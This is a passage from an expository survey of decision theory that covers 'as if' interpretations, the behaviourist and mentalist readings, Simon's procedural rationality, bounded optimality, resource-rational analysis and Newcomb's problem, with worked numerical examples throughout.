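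The main difficulty is that a description can fit every past choice and fail when circumstances change. Suppose a shopkeeper always charges 25 per cent more than an item costs her, because her father did. If a 1 per cent rise in price loses her about 5 per cent of her sales, this happens to be the most profitable price. In general, if the percentage of sales lost is $\varepsilon$ and the unit cost is $c$, the best price is

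$$p^* = c\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon - 1}$$

With $\varepsilon = 5$ and a cost of £8, she should charge £10, and she does. If the cost doubles, she should charge £20, and she does. An economist could watch her for years and conclude that she maximises profit. Then a supermarket opens nearby, customers become more sensitive to price, and $\varepsilon$ rises to 9. The most profitable price for an item that costs £8 is now £9, but she still charges £10. Anyone who knew her father's rule would have predicted this.

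Friedman partly answered this by holding that a hypothesis includes a list of the circumstances in which it works. The formula for bodies falling in a vacuum, for example, works for a metal ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. An economist can therefore add that shopkeepers maximise profit except just after a supermarket opens. But to know this before the supermarket opens, he needs to know something about how shopkeepers set prices. Even if competition eventually drives the shopkeeper out of business or leads her to charge £9, that doesn't help anyone predict next week's price.

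In another example, the leaves of a tree, Friedman denied that such knowledge is necessary. The leaves grow as if each one sought the most sunlight and could move at once to any free position. He thought that where this hypothesis holds would depend on the kind of tree and the soil, and not on the leaves' inability to move. But it also depends on how the leaves reach their positions. If a neighbour puts up a tall fence at noon, leaves that could move would have rearranged themselves by one o'clock, while real leaves would still be in the shade.

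Friedman and Savage also relied on more than predictions. In 1952 they argued that the plausibility of the axioms is indirect evidence that people obey them, since most readers would agree that they wouldn't deliberately violate independence. Starmer points out that this infers what people do from a principle they accept. The argument needs the premise that people rarely act against principles they accept. A well-tested theory of how the mind makes choices could support that premise, but the "as if" method was supposed to make such theories unnecessary. Savage himself is a counterexample, since he admitted that when he first saw Allais's problem, he made the choices that violate independence.

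### The same choices from different beliefs

Even an agent who satisfies all of Savage's axioms may not have the beliefs that his theorem attributes to her. Lyle Zynda made this argument in 2000. Take the probability function $P$ from the theorem and define

$$b = 9P + 1$$

This is not a probability function. It gives impossible events 1 and certain events 10. It isn't additive either, since $b$(rain) and $b$(no rain) always sum to 11, although it is certain that one of the two will happen. Now suppose an agent's degrees of belief are given by $b$, and that she ranks acts by a different rule. She multiplies the utility of each outcome by $b$, adds up the results, and subtracts the sum of the utilities:

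$$\sum u\,b - \sum u = \sum u\,(9P + 1) - \sum u = 9\sum u\,P$$

The result is always nine times the expected utility, so she ranks every act as an expected utility maximiser would. For example, if a bet pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, her degree of belief in winning is 3.7 and the first sum is 37. Subtracting 10 leaves 27, nine times the bet's expected utility of 3. A sure payment of 2 gets $2 \times 10 - 2 = 18$, nine times its expected utility. She prefers the bet, as she would if she had used $P$.

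Philosophers had hoped to show that rational people have probabilistic degrees of belief. They argued that rational preferences satisfy the axioms, and that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms maximises expected utility relative to a probability function. Zynda's example shows that it doesn't follow that rational people have such degrees of belief, because an agent can be described as having certain beliefs without having them. He thought the argument could work only if talk of degrees of belief is just a way of interpreting preferences or is purely qualitative, or if something else, such as simplicity, favours the probabilistic description.

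One reply is that $b$ describes the same beliefs in different units. Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, compares degrees of belief to lengths. If we measured rods by taking nine times their length in metres and adding one, rods of 2 and 3 metres would measure 19 and 28. Laid end to end they would measure 46, so we would combine lengths by adding the two numbers and subtracting one. The arithmetic is odd, but the rods are as long as before. Alan Hájek had said in Zynda's defence that a function like $b$ plainly violates the probability axioms. Elliott answers that this matters only if a person's beliefs have a single correct numerical description, and nobody assumes that lengths have one.

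This reply seems right about $b$, but it doesn't work for every rival description.

 

Suppose Ann and Beth bet on the weather. Ann's credence in rain is 0.4, and she values £10 at 10 whatever the weather. Beth's credence in rain is 0.8, but she values any prize half as much as Ann does when it rains and three times as much when it is dry.

| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| £10 if it rains | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |
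| £10 if it stays dry | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 |

Ann and Beth will make the same choice between any two bets on the weather. They will still choose alike after hearing a forecast if they interpret it in the same way and update their credences by the standard rule. An observer who applied Savage's theorem would assign both a credence of 0.4, because the theorem uses utilities that don't depend on the state. But Beth expects rain and Ann doesn't. Elliott agrees that descriptions like these two represent different psychologies, so the problem Zynda raised remains even if his own example is only a change of units.

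### Summary of choice or state of mind

Whether Ann and Beth differ in any way that matters to decision theory depends on what utilities and credences are. On the behaviourist reading, common in economics, preferring coffee to tea is just choosing coffee over tea, or being disposed to, and utilities and credences summarise such preferences. On the mentalist reading, which most philosophers favour, utilities and credences are states of mind that help to cause choices.

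Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical behaviourism in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". They held that economic theories are about choices, so evidence about the brain can't refute them. Franz Dietrich and Christian List replied in 2016 that beliefs and preferences are as real as the unobservable things in other sciences, such as electrons. They argued that economists should accept beliefs and preferences because these likewise help to explain what we observe. Dietrich and List did not conclude that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes.

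Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behaviourist reading without claiming that minds are irrelevant. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long thought, and researchers have also applied the theory to rats and pigeons. One theory can cover all these choosers if they are consistent, provided it includes no claims about what goes on inside them.

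Thoma's main argument is about explanation. We ordinarily say that someone drank from a mug because she wanted coffee and believed there was coffee in it. The preferences in decision theory are much more specific, such as a preference for drinking coffee on a morning when she isn't running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. Thoma doubts that people have a separate attitude to every such combination. She would rather treat the specific preferences as a record of choices, from which we can infer the simpler desires that explain those choices.

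Thoma concedes one point to mentalism, that the theorist must describe the options as the agent sees them. If a woman picks up a mug of tea because she thinks it is coffee, and picks coffee over tea the next day, her choices look inconsistent only to someone who ignores her mistake. Beck (2024) argues in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that none of the recent philosophical defences of behaviourism succeeds. One reason to doubt Thoma's defence, suggested by the case of Ann and Beth, is that inferring desires from choices also requires assumptions about beliefs, which the choices alone may not settle.

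### Guiding, assessing and explaining

People use decision theory to make their own decisions, to judge other people's, and to explain or predict behaviour. Bermúdez argued that no single interpretation of the theory suits all of these uses. Buchak finds that claim mostly convincing but rejects his further conclusion that the theory can't serve any of them.

A summary of someone's own choices can guide her a little, by showing where they are inconsistent. But if she has never had to choose between two job offers, she can't work out which to take from her past choices. She has to start from what she believes and wants, though she doesn't need to know numbers for either. Guidance therefore requires something close to the mentalist reading.

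The behaviourist reading is enough for assessing whether someone is consistent, as with Allais's gambles. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalist reading is better for describing people but that we can't do without the behaviourist one when the theory serves as a norm. The £40 example suggests why. The agent is indifferent between £40 and a 60 per cent chance of £100. Suppose she also reports that £40 would give her 80 per cent as much satisfaction as £100. If utility is satisfaction, she isn't maximising its expected value, because £40 has a value of 0.8 and the gamble 0.6. But her preferences may still satisfy every axiom, so anyone who calls her irrational needs an argument that von Neumann and Morgenstern didn't supply.

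A critic who wants to judge more than whether Beth's choices are consistent has to look beyond them. He can judge whether she is right to expect rain only if he knows that she expects it. He also needs a standard of what is good to judge whether her aims are worth having, and Bermúdez points out that an agent can use such a standard only through her own beliefs about it.

Explaining choices usually requires the mentalist reading, though predicting them in familiar conditions may not. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatens 600 lives. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the certain option was described as 400 deaths, most preferred the gamble. A theory for assessing these people should arguably treat the two versions as the same problem, but a theory that explains their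 choices has to distinguish them, because the wording changed which option most people preferred.

Even if credences and utilities are real states of mind, the question of how they produce a choice remains open. As Elliott notes, multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the results is only one way an agent's preferences could come to match her expected utilities. The shopkeeper's father might have worked out his 25 per cent from careful estimates of demand, or copied it from the shop next door. Predicting what either of them would do when the supermarket opened would require knowing which the father did. Herbert Simon's work on procedural rationality addressed this kind of question.

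## Cognitive science and AI from 1955: levels and limited computation

In 1955 Herbert Simon argued that economists had credited the people in their models with far more knowledge and computing power than anyone has. He suggested that people often set an aspiration level instead, which is a standard for a good enough result. They then look at the options one at a time and take the first that meets the standard. If none does, they lower it. Simon called this *satisficing*.

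Suppose a woman is selling a house. Each offer is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, and waiting for an offer costs her 2. If she collects 20 offers and takes the best, she can expect about 95, but she has spent 40 on waiting and keeps 55. If instead she takes the first offer of at least 80, she waits for five offers on average, which costs her 10. The offer she accepts averages 90, so she keeps 80. No other policy does better. In general, with a waiting cost of $c$, her aspiration level $a$ should be the one at which the expected improvement from one more offer equals the cost of waiting for it:

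$$\frac{(100-a)^2}{200} = c$$

Satisficing can therefore be the policy with the highest expected utility, but someone has to set the threshold of 80. If the seller solves the equation herself, she has replaced one calculation with another, whereas she doesn't have to calculate anything if her mother told her to hold out for 80.

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon distinguished two senses of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals under the given conditions, and procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". His example was finding the cheapest diet that contains enough protein, vitamins and so on. Given the prices, the substantively rational diet depends on the eater's goals but on nothing else about her. Procedural rationality concerns how she could find that diet.

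For some problems, nobody can find the best solution in a reasonable time. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about $6\times10^{16}$ trips to compare, which would take a computer nearly two years at a billion trips per second. With 25 cities it would take about ten million years. Simon thought there was no point in prescribing a solution that no affordable procedure could reach, so a theory of rationality for such problems had to be a theory of efficient ways to find good solutions. (Mathematicians have since found the shortest trips for some maps with tens of thousands of cities, by ruling out most trips without examining them. Nobody has a method that is fast on every map.)

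Simon also had evidence about how people actually decide. Expert chess players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move, and they stop when a move seems good enough. After the Second World War, young American economists spent a month or more inside large companies. They found that managers needed a way to estimate quantities such as the return on advertising, not advice to set marginal cost equal to marginal revenue.

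Simon's examples suggest that deliberation is "appropriate" if it tends to find good solutions for the effort it takes. On that reading, a standard for procedures depends on a standard for results, much as it did for the utilitarians.

### Marr's cash register

The vision researcher David Marr explained more systematically how one can describe what a system does without describing how it does it. In his book *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels of explanation and introduced them with the example of a cash register.

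A computational-level explanation covers what a machine computes and why. A cash register adds, and Marr pointed out that addition is the right function because its rules are what shoppers expect of a bill. Someone who buys nothing should pay nothing. The total shouldn't depend on the order in which the goods are rung up, or on whether the customer pays for them all together or in two groups. Someone who returns an item she bought should get a full refund.

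The algorithmic level covers how the till represents numbers and which steps it takes to add them. With Arabic numerals it can add the units first and carry, but Roman numerals would require another method. The third level is the physical implementation, which might be toothed wheels or transistors. A child who adds on paper may follow the same algorithm as the till.

Marr's term "computational level" is unfortunate, because this level ignores the steps of the computation. It corresponds roughly to the agent function, but also includes a reason why that function is the right one. Suppose a shop starts offering three tins for the price of two. If a tin costs £1, three tins cost £2 when bought together but £3 when split into two piles and paid for separately. Splitting the goods into piles can now change the total, so a till that adds the prices computes the wrong function, however accurately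 it adds.

Behaviour can still provide clues about the algorithm. A child who says that 47 and 38 make 75 has probably forgotten to carry, while one who says 84 may have lost track while counting on her fingers. Psychologists also use how long people take to answer. A description of the till as an adding machine leaves out such mistakes and delays.

### Knowledge without a mechanism

Allen Newell, Simon's long-time collaborator, proposed a similar division for AI. Engineers already described computers at several levels, from electrical circuits up to programs. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, added a level above the program. At this level, an agent has only goals, knowledge and a set of possible actions. One law governs its behaviour, the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that one of its actions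 will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. The law doesn't specify the mechanism, which belongs to the level below, the symbol level, which contains data structures and the procedures that operate on them.

Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so as to compute its behaviour from the principle of rationality, which says that an agent chooses actions it knows will lead to its goals. Knowledge in this sense isn't a list stored inside the agent. An observer can often predict what an agent will do by looking at its surroundings and working out what they would do there if they had the agent's goals.

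One of Newell's examples shows how much the symbol level can matter. Two squares are removed from opposite corners of a chessboard, and the task is to cover the other 62 with dominoes that cover two squares each. Someone who represents the problem as a search through possible arrangements has an enormous amount of work to do. Considering the colours of the squares makes it easier to see that the task is impossible. Every domino covers one square of each colour, but opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. At the knowledge level, anyone who knows the rules already knows that the task is impossible, because an agent's knowledge at that level includes everything that follows from what it knows.

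Newell admitted that real people don't know all those consequences. He regarded the knowledge level as an approximation, good for predicting that a man will find his own bedroom and poor for predicting whether he will remember a telephone number he has just looked up. Friedman had made a similar concession about his formula for falling bodies. But Newell also had a theory of the level below, which could explain where the approximation would fail. (How an agent should act while it is uncertain about the consequences of its own knowledge later became a research problem in agent foundations.)

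The knowledge level has another gap, which Newell called "radical incompleteness". In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a king makes his daughter's lover choose between two identical doors. One has a tiger behind it, and the other has a beautiful woman he would have to marry. The princess finds out which is which and signals to him, and the story ends when he opens the door she indicates. She wants him to live but doesn't want her rival to have him, and we couldn't work out which door she chose even from a complete account of what she knows.

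An economist would give the princess a utility for each outcome and compare them. Newell knew of this solution but thought it gave up his aim, which was to derive actions from goals and knowledge of how the world works. He objected that a complete set of preferences over every possible situation simply specifies the choices. This objection is fair if the utilities come from her choices, as on the behaviourist reading of decision theory. It seems less fair if they describe how much she really wants each outcome, though her two wishes may never have been definite enough to be described this way.

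### From the best act to the best program

Russell and Subramanian tried to provide something Simon hadn't, a general way of determining which procedure an agent with limited powers ought to use. They began by comparing four properties that a designer might want an agent to have, which they call perfect rationality, calculative rationality, metalevel rationality and bounded optimality.

Suppose a man is at a station where two trains are about to leave, and it would take him five minutes to work out which is faster. If he were perfectly rational, he would maximise expected utility at every instant, so he would board the faster train at once. If he is calculatively rational, he eventually finds what would have been the right answer when he started, but by then both trains have gone. If he is metalevel rational, he uses the combination of calculating and boarding that works out best for this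 decision, but identifying that combination also takes time. If he is bounded-optimal, he follows the rule that does best over all the stations he might find himself at, among the rules his brain can carry out. That rule may be "take the first train going the right way".

A program is bounded-optimal for a machine $M$ if no other program that $M$ can run has an agent function with higher expected utility:

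$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs the machine can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is a range of environments, each with a probability. Perfect rationality has the same form, except that the maximum is over all agent functions, including those that no program on $M$ implements. Computability requires only that some program eventually gives the answer, so a computable function is not feasible in this sense if no program on $M$ gives the answer on time.

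Some program always meets the new standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has $2^{26}$ bits, so it can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Very few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian do not say which.

This norm applies to programs but judges them only by their behaviour. Choosing the best program is equivalent to choosing the best feasible function and then any program that implements it. The machine's internals matter because they determine which functions are feasible.

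The norm also does not imply that every act of a bounded-optimal program is good. The man at the station, for example, will sometimes take the slower train. Russell and Subramanian compare their approach to the shift in ethics from judging single acts to judging general policies, though they note that philosophers made that shift for other reasons. Rule utilitarians would go further and call the act right because the policy is right, but the definition of bounded optimality does not require this.

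Moving from acts to programs can also change the results of game theory. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If players with unlimited computational power play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout, because defection is best in the last round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that if the players are instead simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. In the simplest case, a machine with too few states to count to 100 can't cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect in the hundredth.

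### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian studied an automatic mail sorter to show that one can construct a bounded-optimal agent. The sorter scans the postcode on a letter and sends the letter to a bin. If it hasn't dealt with one letter before the next arrives, the letters jam. It can run several recognition programs one after another, and when it has to act, it follows the best one that has finished.

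Suppose a mail-sorting machine has two recognition programs. The fast one takes 1 second and reads half of all postcodes correctly, while the slow one takes 4 seconds and reads 90 per cent correctly. The machine should run only the fast program if it knows the next letter will come after 3 seconds, and only the slow one if it knows the letter will come after 5. If there is no deadline, but a correct reading is worth 1 and each second subtracts $c$, the slow program is worth $0.9 - 4c$ and the fast one $0.5 - c$, so the slow one is better as long as $c$ is below about 0.13. Russell and Subramanian prove that whenever the deadline is known, or there is no deadline and each second subtracts a fixed amount, some single recognition program is at least as good as any sequence of them.

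The case is different if the next letter's arrival time is uncertain. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to come at any time from 0 to 10 seconds, and the sorter gets a signal just in time to avoid a jam. If the sorter hasn't read the current letter by then, that letter goes into a reject bin and counts for nothing.

| Program | Share of letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Fast only | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
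| Slow only | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Slow, then fast | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Fast, then slow | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 |

The best program runs the fast recogniser first, although half the time the slow one will also finish and make the fast one's answer redundant. Without interruptions, the last two programs would give the same answers. But letters can interrupt them, so even the order of their internal steps affects their behaviour, and they have different agent functions.

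Russell and Subramanian simulated a letter sorter with 40 possible networks, of which the slower ones were more accurate. At the best speed, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence also coped better when the letters' arrival times became more variable.

These results assume that the designer knows each network's accuracy and speed, and how often letters arrive. Russell and Subramanian also show that if a learning method finds networks close to the best and estimates their accuracy well, the resulting sorter is close to bounded-optimal. The optimum is still only the best among programs that combine a small set of networks in one particular way. Nobody could search all the programs that fit in the machine's memory in a similar way.

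### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict optimality is also fragile. A slightly faster processor might make a different program best. Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and they usually ignore constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian adapt this idea. A program $l$ is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is some fixed factor $k$ such that, in every sufficiently complex environment, $l$ on a machine $k$ times as fast does at least as well as any other program on the original machine. More exactly, let $W_n(p, M)$ be the lowest value that a program $p$ gets on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be the same machine made $k$ times as fast. Then $l$ qualifies if there are numbers $k$ and $N$ such that, for every rival program $p$ and every $n$ above $N$,

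$$W_n(l, kM) \geq W_n(p, M)$$

With this looser standard, one program can handle many kinds of time pressure. It runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, in that order, until it is time to act. If the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds, the program for an 8-second deadline is at least as good as any program that finishes in 5. It finishes after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. A factor of four is always enough, because the first program with a long enough deadline has a deadline less than twice the real one, and all the programs before it together take less time than it does.

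The definition places no limit on $k$, so a program that needed a machine a trillion times as fast would still satisfy it. Russell and Subramanian accept that an enormous $k$ would make the result uninteresting.

### Functions that take too long

The travelling salesman problem illustrates one way a norm on behaviour can be unsuitable for any real agent. If meeting the norm requires computing an intractable function, no feasible program can meet it except on small problems. A function is intractable, roughly, if the time needed to compute it increases extremely quickly as the problem grows.

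In 2008 the psychologist Iris van Rooij defended the tractable cognition thesis, that people's cognitive capacities are limited to functions they could compute with realistic amounts of time and memory. If the thesis is right, psychologists can reject some theories at Marr's computational level without an experiment. A theory is false if it holds that people compute a function in daily life that is intractable for problems of the size they face.

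Van Rooij proposed that cognitive theories should meet a more generous standard of tractability, which lets the computation a function requires grow exponentially as long as the growth is confined to some feature of the problem that stays small in practice. Suppose a traveller wants to pack each of 100 items if its value exceeds the bother of carrying it, but an item's value can depend on which others she takes. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations. But if the values of only ten items depend on one another, she can compare the 1,024 combinations of those ten and judge the other 90 one by one.

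A common reply is that people only approximate the function. That may be true, but for some problems even a good approximation is thought to be intractable, so anyone who gives this reply needs to argue that the approximation is easier to compute.

If "ought" implies "can", it is false that the salesman ought to take the shortest trip when the problem is intractable and he has no way of finding it. A shorter trip is still better than a longer one, and bounded optimality needs only a ranking of this kind. The designer uses $V$ to compare the programs that the machine can run, none of which implements the perfectly rational agent function.

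### Deciding how to decide

Limits on computation also create a problem for norms when thinking uses time or other resources. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary rationality from what he called type II rationality, which means maximising expected utility after taking into account the resources used in deliberation. This invites the regress that Bales and Railton discussed in ethics, because an agent who should weigh the resources needed to calculate should also weigh the resources needed for that weighing.

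It doesn't help much if each further decision takes less effort. Suppose calculating takes 2 units of effort, deciding whether to calculate takes 1, deciding whether to decide takes a half, and so on. The total never exceeds 4, but an agent that has to settle each question before the one below it can never begin, because no question comes first. There is also little reason to expect the effort to shrink because, as Russell and Subramanian note, choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem.

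The economist Barton Lipman argued in 1991 that one could consistently represent an agent who has taken everything into account. He treated the choice of an act, the choice of a way to choose it, and all the further choices as a single sequence, and gave conditions under which the sequence settles down, so that another level adds nothing. His argument doesn't give a real person a way to become such an agent.

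Bounded optimality stops the regress by leaving the optimising to the designer. The agent doesn't have to find $l_{\text{opt}}$ or know that it is running it. If some deliberation about deliberation is worthwhile, the best program will contain exactly that much, and the machine will carry it out without first computing whether to. On Russell and Subramanian's reading, Good was trying to find the best deliberation for each decision separately. They note that Good's idea and bounded optimality coincide for a single decision in a single situation. But in that case a designer who knew the situation could write the right answer into the program, so the agent wouldn't need to deliberate.

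Like a utilitarian criterion of rightness, the definition of bounded optimality specifies which programs are best whether or not anyone can find them. It doesn't tell the designer how long to search. She too is an agent with limited time, who can't search through $2^{2^{26}}$ programs, and if she asks how much of that time to spend searching, the regress begins again. In practice, she will stop at a program that seems good enough. She also has to supply the probabilities of the environments. The agent needn't have any credences about them, so a machine could be bounded-optimal given its designer's probabilities and still do badly in the environment it actually faces.

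### People with limited resources

Psychologists have since turned bounded optimality into a method for studying the mind. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from the difficulty that infinitely many mechanisms could have produced any given behaviour. To narrow them down, a researcher first describes the problem that people are solving, then makes assumptions about which mental operations they have available and what these cost. The next step is to derive the mechanism that would make the best use of those operations. Finally the researcher compares its predictions with data and revises the assumptions if necessary. In simplified notation, the mechanism is

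$$h^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{h \in H_B} \; \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(h)]$$

where $H_B$ is the set of heuristics that the brain $B$ can carry out.

Lieder and Griffiths derive this norm from a broader definition, in which the best mind is the one whose actions lead to the best life. That definition has no separate term for mental effort. Effort now is bad because it takes time and attention from later decisions. Over a whole life, then, the standard again concerns what the agent does and what comes of it, even though it looks like a norm on the process when two heuristics lead to the same choice with different amounts of effort.

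Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, learning and cognitive development have already solved this equation for most decisions, so a person can rely on a simple rule without solving the equation or discovering the rule on the spot. These processes take the place of Russell and Subramanian's designer. Because the processes have limits too, Lieder and Griffiths don't expect the rules to be perfect.

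One of the habits they discuss had already interested Simon. Experimenters show people a random sequence in which 70 per cent of the symbols are X and 30 per cent are O, and pay them for predicting the next one. Always predicting X would be right 70 per cent of the time. Most people instead predict X about 70 per cent of the time, which makes them right in only

$$0.7\times0.7 + 0.3\times0.3 = 58\%$$

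of cases. To explain such habits, Edward Vul and colleagues worked out how many mental simulations an agent should run before each decision. A simple version of the idea is that people imagine what might come next and predict that. Someone who imagines one symbol will predict X 70 per cent of the time. Someone who imagines three and goes with the majority will be right about 61 per cent of the time. If each prediction takes 2 seconds plus 1 for every symbol imagined, the first person gets 11.6 right per minute and the second only 7.4. So the lazier method is better.

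However, someone who says X every time, without imagining anything, gets 21 right per minute. Imagining one symbol is best only if this rule isn't among the available heuristics. A researcher could leave the rule out because people actually have difficulty with it, or because the model then fits the data.

Critics have objected that resource-rational analysis can make any behaviour optimal if researchers have enough freedom in setting computational costs. A researcher could assign zero cost to whatever heuristic a person seems to use and give every alternative a cost too large for any gain in accuracy to offset, which would make the person resource-rational by construction. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, complains that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes slide from using optimality as a researcher's tool to claiming that people really are resource-rational,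 and argues that the two should stay separate.

In their reply to commentators, Lieder and Griffiths largely accept this. They say that assuming optimality is a way to search for hypotheses, and that its successes show that it is useful, not that it is true. They agree that researchers should measure the relevant limits, and concede that nobody has yet solved the problems with testing how rational people are, given their resources. This answers the charge that they were assuming what they set out to prove, but it makes the method less useful for finding out whether people think as well as they can.

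The method can still make predictions that turn out to be wrong, though, because researchers don't always allow themselves so much freedom. In one standard task, people watch moving dots and judge whether more are moving left or right, and they earn more the more correct judgements they make per second. Theorists have derived how much evidence people should gather before answering, and Holmes and Cohen (2014) found that people gather more. A psychologist could save the theory by adding a penalty for errors to it, but she would then have to show that the same penalty also predicts what people do in other tasks.

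Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus objected that common failures of memory are plainly not the best a brain could do. Lieder and Griffiths answered that a mechanism has to be judged by its average performance across all the situations it is adapted to, not by a few mistakes. They added that human memory might suit the problems of our ancestors, who had to find their way home but not memorise ten-digit numbers. Their first point is right, just as one misread postcode doesn't show that a sorter is badly designed. Their second point gives researchers another assumption they can adjust, since our knowledge of the ancestral environment is patchy.

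*Holistic resource-rational analysis* (Haas and Klein, 2020) raises a further difficulty about measuring costs. Mental processes compete for shared resources, so the cost of using one depends on what else the mind is doing, and a cost measured for one task alone may not hold in other situations. Lieder and Griffiths welcomed the suggestion to study the processes together but defended starting with one at a time.

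Researchers also dispute whether resource rationality is a norm at all. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts it as a method but not as a standard for judging people. Lieder and Griffiths reply that its authority comes from expected utility theory, since a resource-rational mind gets its owner the most long-run utility that its limits allow. If so, it can't be better justified than expected utility theory, and decision theorists disagree about how to calculate the expected utility of an act that is also evidence about the state of the world.

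## Newcomb's problem from 1969: beliefs during deliberation

Carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor is evidence of it, so the chance of rain is the same whichever act the owner is considering. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick published a case in which an act is strong evidence about something it cannot influence. He named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb.

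An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1 million or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that one, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. She knows all this, and that the predictor is hardly ever wrong.

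| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. But nearly everyone who takes both finds the opaque box empty, while nearly everyone who takes only the opaque box finds $1,000,000 in it. Nozick noticed that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. The disagreement persists in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, in which 39.0 per cent of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one.

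### Two ways to weight an outcome

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, weights each outcome by the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act:

$$V(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\,U(A \wedge S_i)$$

If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and each dollar has a utility of 1, the two options are worth

$$V(\text{one}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

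$$V(\text{both}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

By this standard she should take one box. With these prizes, taking one box is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) grew out of a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972. Several versions exist. Lewis's own (1981) uses hypotheses $K_i$ about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does, and weights each one by her present credence in it:

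$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(K_i)\,U(K_i \wedge A)$$

The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. If her credence that it is full is $q$, taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$, which is \$1,000 more whatever $q$ is.

The argument from the two columns can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He ignores that studying makes him more likely to pass. Scientific American (1974) discussed readers' letters about Newcomb's problem, many of which objected on similar grounds that the argument requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, which they are not in this problem. Causal theorists reply that only causal independence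 matters. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads again, but arranging for the first toss to land heads would not cause the second to do so.

Philosophers usually offer both formulas as criteria for acts. Each formula ranks the options, given credences and utilities, without specifying steps for the agent to follow. A woman who takes both boxes because she likes the look of the glass one satisfies CDT just as much as one who does the calculation. Still, the credences in the formulas are the agent's own. If she believed that her choice would change the past prediction, then by CDT she ought to take one box. So whether an act satisfies either theory depends on what the agent believes, and the rest of this debate is largely about which of her beliefs count and when.

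### Why ain'cha rich?

If 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, the one-boxers leave with $990,000 on average and the two-boxers with $11,000. One-boxers ask two-boxers "why ain'cha rich?", arguing that the rational choice should not leave people so much poorer.

Gibbard and Harper answered in 1978, and Lewis in 1981, that the predictor rewards irrationality. On their view, the one-boxers are rich because the predictor expected them to be irrational and left them a million dollars in advance. Among people whose opaque box was full, those who took both boxes got $1,000 more than those who took one, and the same is true among people whose opaque box was empty. Each two-boxer would have left with $1,000 less if she had taken one box. The two sides agree on these figures but disagree over whether to compare everyone who took one box with everyone who took both, or only people whose opaque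 boxes had the same contents.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, object to the charge of irrationality. They concede that one can invent a predictor to reward any silly rule, such as always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet, but argue that we already know from other cases that the alphabetical rule is silly, whereas the rationality of taking one box is still in dispute. They add that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what it expects people to take, not to how they decide. This is a fair point against the complaint that the problem is rigged, but it doesn't persuade a causal theorist, who will say that she can't affect the prediction once she is looking at the boxes.

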